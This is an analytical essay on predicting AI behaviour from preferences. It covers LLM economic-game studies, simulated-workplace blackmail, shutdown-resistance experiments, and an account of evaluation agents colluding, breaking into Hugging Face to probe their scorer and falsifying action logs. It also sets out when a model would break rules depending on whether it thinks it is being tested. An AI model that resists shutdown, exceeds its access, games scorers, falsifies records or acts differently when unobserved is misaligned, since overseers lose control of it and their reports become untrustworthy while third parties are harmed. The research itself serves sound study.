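If a system must pick a side, a forecaster can expect a better prediction if she ignores its neutral answers when she ranks its values. If it will be free to ask a question or decline, she also needs to predict when it will do so, and she can't predict that from a ranking of values. She also can't easily make the system follow the ranking. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the values into its standing instructions, but this did not reliably bring its choices in the dilemmas closer to the ranking, and it made the Claude models' choices less consistent with their rankings.

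### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

Another approach is to infer preferences from what a model does in one complex task and use them to predict what it does in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) did this with three games. In each game, a language model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule it is given. Both players receive 10 tokens per round and choose a number from 0 to 10.

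- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk game, the players may lose part of what they kept unless their contributions reach a threshold.
- In the common-pool game, the number is the effort a player puts into harvesting a shared resource, which collapses if the players take too much.

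The choices also affect an environmental score, which never counts towards anyone's earnings. Apart from a constant that sets the scale, the utility function is

$$U = w_M(1-s)\,X + w_M\,s\,Y + w_E\,E - w_Q\,|X-Y|$$

where $X$ is the model's own earnings, $Y$ is the partner's and $E$ is the environmental score. The weights $w_M$, $w_Q$ and $w_E$ measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The altruism share $s$ is 0 for a player that cares only about its own money and 1 for one that cares only about the partner's.

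Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to that player and 0.8 to the partner, so the player loses 0.4. A player that cares only about the two players' money, with weight $s$ on the partner's and $1-s$ on its own, will contribute if $0.8\,s > 0.4\,(1-s)$, that is, if $s$ is above one third. But if the partner copies the player's previous move, even a selfish player has a reason to contribute, because giving up 0.4 now brings in 0.8 in the next round, when the partner contributes an extra token. An observer who assumed that players never look ahead would mistake this player for an altruist.

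Abels and colleagues therefore estimate how a model makes decisions at the same time as they estimate what it wants. With probability $\epsilon$, the player has a lapse and picks one of the 11 numbers at random. Otherwise it considers only the current round with probability $\omega$ and all the remaining rounds with probability $1-\omega$:

$$P(a) = (1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{all}}(a) + \omega\, p_{\text{one}}(a)\big] + \frac{\epsilon}{11}$$

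Both $p_{\text{all}}$ and $p_{\text{one}}$ come from the logit formula, with a bonus or penalty for repeating the previous move. The player may also give later rounds less weight. Suppose a player that looks ahead would contribute all 10 tokens 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would do so 5% of the time. If $\omega$ is 0.2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.11, the predicted probability of contributing all 10 tokens is 0.89 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05) + 0.01, or about 66%.

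This combined model predicted held-out choices better than one that fitted preferences but assumed nearly perfect decisions. The model does not solve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that other combinations of preferences and mistakes might fit equally well. They reduce the ambiguity by varying the number of rounds and the partner's rule. In the last round, for example, planning ahead makes no difference, so a selfish player no longer has a reason to contribute to a partner that copies it.

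### Questionnaires and games

The researchers also gave the same three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, 15 tests of social and environmental preferences. Ten were established instruments, most of which ask people to divide money between themselves and others or give some to an environmental cause. Economists have started to give such tasks to language models. Abels and colleagues cite Cook and co-authors, who in 2026 estimated models' aversion to inequality from how they divided money.

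The models appeared less selfish in the questionnaires than in the games. When the researchers gave them no instructions about what to value, all three models weighed their partner's money about equally with their own in the questionnaires, but gave it almost no weight in any of the games. They also cared less about the environment in the games. Poor planning can't explain the whole difference, because even in the last round of every game, when there were no later rounds to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the preferences fitted to their questionnaire answers predicted.

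Part of the difference in environmental concern may come from a difference in stakes. The questionnaires offered money for a stated environmental cause or for retiring pollution permits, while the games used abstract units. A model could reasonably care more about the cause or the permits than about abstract units. The difference in stakes doesn't explain why the models became more selfish about money, which was the same in both.

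To test transfer between games, Abels and colleagues gave the language models 23 personas with known priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They fitted the combined model to one game and applied it unchanged to another, using the new game's rules. They compared its predictions with those of an ideal player that pursued the persona's intended priorities almost perfectly. The transferred model predicted the actual choice more often than the ideal player did in 15 of the 18 combinations of language model, original game and new game. It did modestly worse in the other three, which were Qwen's two transfers to the common-pool game and Muse's transfer from that game to the public goods game.

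In all 18 combinations, the transferred model also better predicted how choices would be spread from 0 to 10. It predicted the resulting earnings and environmental scores less reliably. Those predictions were always better than the ideal player's when the transfer started from the collective-risk game, but always worse when it went from the common-pool game to the public goods game. The collective-risk game was the most useful to learn from, perhaps because it combines the personal cost of contributing with the threat of a shared loss.

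This is good evidence that something carries over from one game to another, but it may not be a stable preference of the language model. The prompts for both games contained the persona's instructions, so a model that merely followed them would show some consistency. Abels and colleagues also transferred the estimates of lapses and planning with the preferences, and did not measure how much each contributed. Even explicit instructions had different effects in different games. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

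The results also do not show that any game predicts behaviour better than a questionnaire, because the questionnaires failed to predict the choices of models without personas, while the transfers between games used models with personas. In one fairer comparison, the models had the same personas throughout, and the weights on money and the environment in one game generally matched those in another game more closely than they matched the questionnaires.

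### How far the test is from the measurement

The scores in these studies are not on a common scale, but we can compare what changed between the measurement and the test.

| Study | Preferences measured from | Behaviour predicted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Ackerman | Choices between outcomes | Choices between new pairs of them | Only the pairs |
| Slama and colleagues | Choices between recipients | Advice to a user about them | Who the choice is for |
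| Mahajan and colleagues | Choices between abstract values | Choices in dilemmas | The values come with a story |
| Abels and colleagues | Play in one game | Play in another game | The rules, but not the kinds of payoff |
| Abels and colleagues | Questionnaires | Play in games | A partner, several rounds and competing goals |
| Slama and colleagues | Choices between recipients | Accuracy on reading questions | The model no longer chooses a recipient |
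| Zhou and Ackerman | Choices between outcomes | Quality of writing | The model no longer chooses an outcome |

The donation study provides the cleanest evidence that preferences predict behaviour less well in tasks less similar to the one used to measure them, because it used the same models and recipients throughout. The correlation with preference was strongest for advice about pairs of recipients, weaker for dividing a sum of money and generally weaker still for refusals, and it had no consistent direction for accuracy. Some of this decline may be statistical, because accuracy hardly varied between recipients and random errors could easily change their order.

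How similar two tasks look is a poor guide to whether a prediction will transfer between them. Harvesting a shared resource looks quite different from contributing to a public good, but a model's behaviour in one game helped to predict its behaviour in the other. In the writing contest, the sponsor offered exactly the kind of outcome that the model had just ranked, but the ranking did not help to predict the model's behaviour. Both games involved choosing between actions with known payoffs, whereas the contest involved writing an essay, and nothing about the essay depended on which lives the sponsor would save.

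A forecaster should therefore first ask whether the system will be choosing between options whose utilities she has measured. If an AI purchasing agent has to pick a supplier, its forced choices between suppliers are probably a good guide to which one it will pick. They are a much weaker guide to how carefully it will check the contract afterwards, and she would do better to measure that directly.

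## How agents behave in simulations and in deployment

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, search the web or send messages, and that keeps working until it considers its task finished. Nobody gives it a list of actions to choose from, so a forecaster can't measure the utility of each one in advance, but can still work out which actions would help the agent reach its goal and predict that it will take them. Researchers have compared such predictions with what agents did in simulations and, since the summer of 2026, in a well-documented attack on a real company.

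### Blackmail in simulated workplaces

In 2025, Anthropic had models from several developers work autonomously in simulated companies and placed obstacles in the way of their goals. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of the resulting article, *Agentic Misalignment*. Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to do harm, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion.

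Omohundro predicted behaviour of this general kind in his 2008 argument about instrumental convergence, long before anyone could test it, because an agent can't finish its task if someone replaces it. But we can't use his argument to predict how often agents will behave this way, or whether an agent will blackmail someone, argue its case or give up. The experimenters also built the scenarios so that harm would serve the model's goal. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

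A model might resist replacement because it has a task to finish or because it values its own survival. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* points out that some models blackmailed people when threatened only with replacement, which hints that they value survival. It adds that explicit safety warnings in the prompt did not end the harmful behaviour. But a simulated company contains so many people, messages and instructions that it is hard to tell what a model was responding to.

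### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested models in a much simpler situation. A model worked through a series of maths problems, and partway through it received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The experimenters counted the model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to complete the task.

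In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar environment to find out why. Three explanations of the resistance lead to different predictions:

| What the model wants | Shutdown before the task is finished | Shutdown after the task | Shutdown, then deletion and replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| To survive | Resists | Resists | Resists more |
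| To finish the task, whatever else the user says | Resists | Complies | Resists as before |
| To do what the user considers most important | Depends on which instruction seems to have priority | Complies | Complies if the priority is clear |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested 1,000 times in each condition. With no advance instruction about shutdown, it complied in 7% of runs. Only immediately asking for the next problem counted as complying, so the other 93% of runs were not necessarily sabotage. Often the model tried to submit its answers early or save its work. When the prompt told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84% of runs. In the remaining runs, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.

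They then told the model that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others, and compliance rose to 100%. It stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. Compliance was also 100% under the original instructions when the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs under the clarified instructions and when the shutdown came late.

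These results are strong evidence against the first row of the table, at least as an account of a strong drive. They also rule out the second row in its strict form, since a model that cared only about finishing would have ignored the clarification. But they fit a model that values both finishing and obeying. Suppose that finishing the maths is worth 1 to a model, obeying the shutdown is worth $w$, and resisting would give it an 80% chance of finishing. It resists when $w$ is below 0.8. If a clearer instruction raises $w$ from 0.5 to 2, the model will comply every time, even though its reason to avoid shutdown hasn't changed.

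A commenter on the Google DeepMind post made essentially this objection. He thinks the model's reasoning identifies staying on as helpful, but that an explicit instruction outweighs this. He expects such reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubts that anyone can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that the results show only a narrow form of instrumental reasoning, about one task and one obstacle, and are not evidence that training has made models seek to preserve themselves in general. The commenter answered that the narrow form was what had worried him, because the same reasoning applies to many tasks.

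Both sides predict the same behaviour in this environment. They disagree about what an agent will do when its instructions don't mention the conflict, which is where a forecaster most needs help. Judging by the 7% figure, which applies to that case, she should expect an agent to protect its unfinished work, though not necessarily by sabotage.

Palisade's 2025 article *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes a series of increasingly firm prompts, the last of which gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell as the instructions became clearer, but it did not disappear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves. The larger study also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where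 developers put their standing instructions, than when it came from the user. A forecaster who assumed that models give more weight to a developer's instructions would have predicted the opposite.

Not all models resisted shutdown, either. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results for twelve of Palisade's thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will do so when the result would be a catastrophe. The shutdown tests support the first claim. To support the second, we would need to know how models weigh an unfinished task against far greater harm, which a series of maths problems can't test.

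### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken in the intended way, so some agents had tasks that nobody could complete honestly. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but many found a way to communicate, and some went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

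OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

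Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, so that the agents could get their cheating past it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. This counts against the explanation in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which said in its account of OpenAI's first report that the agents were looking for the answers.

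The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not enabled any such check, so an agent could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flag.

### What a model of score-seeking predicts

Suppose we model each agent as maximising its score on the task. What we predict then depends almost entirely on what it believes:

| Can it produce the flag? | What it thinks the scorer checks | Best action for its score |
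|---|---|---|
| No | Only the flag | Look for the answer |
| Yes | Only the flag | Submit it and stop |
| Yes | The flag and how the agent got it | Find out how the check works and get around it |

The agents were in the third situation. Say an agent is 90% sure that the scorer checks its method, so it has a 10% chance of passing if it submits the flag now. If more research would give it a 30% chance of defeating the check, its chance of passing rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%. An agent that cares only about its score will therefore keep researching, even if that involves breaking into another company's servers.

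A forecaster who knew what OpenAI's scorer actually checked would have put the agents in the second row and predicted that they would cheat quietly and finish early. The theorems about world models gave her a reason to start by assuming that a capable agent's beliefs are true. That assumption would have been wrong here, because the agents got no feedback about the scorer until after they submitted. They spent much of their effort trying to get such feedback.

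It is easy to explain the attack as score-seeking now that we know what the agents believed, but fewer people had predicted it. From earlier evidence, a forecaster could have concluded at most that agents with impossible tasks would probably cheat. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already described systems that cheated on tests while aware that their users didn't want them to. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the report's forum version, said that people had long expected deceptive and resourceful pursuit of arbitrary goals, but that he at least had not foreseen details such as agents recruiting each other for sacrifices.

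Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five mistaken assumptions in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Before she saw the records, she thought that a few agents were involved, that they had hardly communicated, and that they wanted the answer keys. She also did not expect them to take risks for each other or to go to such lengths to falsify the records of their own actions. She studies such behaviour professionally and the attack had already happened, but she still misjudged its scale and purpose.

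Some agents reasoned much as the theory describes. One was about to try tampering with the scoring process but dropped the plan after estimating that it had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining the task.

Other agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which an agent that wanted only its own score would not do. Many of these agents thought that they had already lost, however, because they had seen the flag too early and expected the scorer to disqualify them. Let $s$ be an agent's own chance of passing, $N$ the number of agents it could help, $d$ the increase in each one's chance, and $w$ the weight it puts on another agent's success compared with its own. It gains by the sacrifice if

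$$w \times N \times d > s$$

Suppose an agent could raise 300 other agents' chances by one percentage point each by giving up its own chance. It would need a $w$ of only 1/300 to do so if its own chance were 1%, but 1/6 if its own chance were 50%. The sacrifices of agents that considered themselves disqualified are therefore weak evidence of concern for others. An agent that gave up a large remaining budget after others pressed it to is harder to explain, although it too believed that it was probably disqualified.

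Even a small $w$ needs an explanation. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the message board as instructions. Most were also copies of the same model, which would give an evidential agent another reason to help. Whatever the reason, the agents that ended their own runs for the group do not seem to have had a strong drive to keep running.

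### How firm the finding about motives is

The investigators had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack at its busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons. The system labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and the labels alone don't show that agents wanted information about the scorer instead of answers. Stronger evidence for this is that the agents could already produce the flags and many were confident their tasks had no legitimate solution.

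The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The inquiry covered only dates that OpenAI chose and seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and some readers objected that the inquiry was not independent.

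A more serious problem for prediction is that the investigators could not run the main model again. The score-seeking account implies that the same agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known that the scorer checked only the flag. OpenAI has deactivated the model, so nobody outside the company can test this. The account also would not have covered every agent. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack, but at least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out.

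### Systematic and random errors

If an agent does something its developers didn't want, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or it may just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much each contributes. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

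Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is narrower than the coherence tested by preference cycles, because it covers only repeated attempts at one task.

For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic checks the model's code passed and used the squared difference from a perfect record as the error. A check that the model passes with probability $p$ then has a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. Here are three invented agents:

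| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same half of the checks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each check half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes each check 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions are also harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence and similar accuracy.

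Setting a larger reasoning budget, on the other hand, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors tended to be less consistent on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent carrying out a task can seldom do this, because it can't undo its first action and try again.

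Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the share of error that is random doesn't measure how large the error is. The third agent in the table has the highest error-incoherence but is by far the most reliable. A very capable system could pursue a goal effectively while making very few errors, nearly all of them random. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper with Hägele, replied that we would be in a much better position with a system that had so little bias. That is true if the bias measures distance from what people want, but it is less reassuring if the researchers measured it on exam questions and the system has other goals elsewhere.

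One author also accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word for consistency across repeated attempts, and that he and his coauthors had not studied whether errors within a single attempt are correlated. Consistency within an attempt matters more for a long task.

The result about length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

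An agent can also take different actions in pursuit of the same goal. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply with the shutdown warning, its actions varied a lot between runs. It submitted early in some, saved its results in others and inspected files in others. But in the version with an advance warning, its reasoning mentioned completing or preserving its work every time. A forecaster could easily have predicted the purpose of the model's next command, but not the command itself.

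Hägele and colleagues chose tasks whose scores matched what the developers wanted, and they expect bias to dominate where the scores don't. This qualification is relevant to the Hugging Face attack because ExploitGym had many tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, and hundreds of agents converged on the same unwanted aim.

### When a model recognises a test

Everything a forecaster learns from a simulation depends on the model treating it like the real thing. Suppose a model would gain $B$ by breaking a rule in real use and lose $C$ by breaking it in a test, where someone is watching. If it thinks that it is in a test with probability $t$, it breaks the rule when

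$$(1-t) \times B > t \times C, \quad \text{or} \quad t < \frac{B}{B+C}$$

The clinic's threshold applies here too. If $B$ is 1 and $C$ is 4, the threshold is 20%. A model that is 90% sure it is being tested will keep the rule every time, but the same model will break it in deployment if it thinks the chance of a test is only 5%. Its preferences and decision rule are the same in both cases. The tester has observed a different decision from the one she wanted to predict, so repeating the test won't help.

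Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle it had to solve. Without an advance warning about shutdown, it failed to comply in 93% of runs and wondered this in 33% of those, or about 31% of all runs. With a warning, it failed to comply in 16% of runs and wondered this in 89% of those, or about 14% of all runs. A model that mistakes a shutdown for part of a puzzle might not resist a real one. But the figures don't show that the suspicion caused the resistance, because Google DeepMind doesn't report how often the model had the same suspicion in runs where it complied.

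A test can mislead even if the model hasn't concluded that it is being tested. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter discusses a benchmark question from a traveller choosing between an elephant trek and an elephant sanctuary. Most writing that mentions both comes from animal advocates, so a model that continues the familiar pattern will recommend the sanctuary. The same model may still ignore animals when it books a whole holiday, so the newsletter recommends hiding such choices inside long, realistic tasks. It also suggests worrying about tests that are easier to pass when the model knows it is being tested. Knowing that a question tests honesty makes it easier to give the approved answer, while knowing that a physics problem is a test doesn't help anyone solve it.

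The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so because they knew they were being scored, whereas the model of rule-breaking above assumes that a test makes an agent more careful. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' records showed a clear interest in falsifying the log of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries, apparently all small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not the people who might read the log later. They made no comparable effort to disguise their written reasoning, which the same people could read. To predict how such an agent will behave, a forecaster needs to know who or what the agent thinks is judging it, and what it thinks that judge can see.
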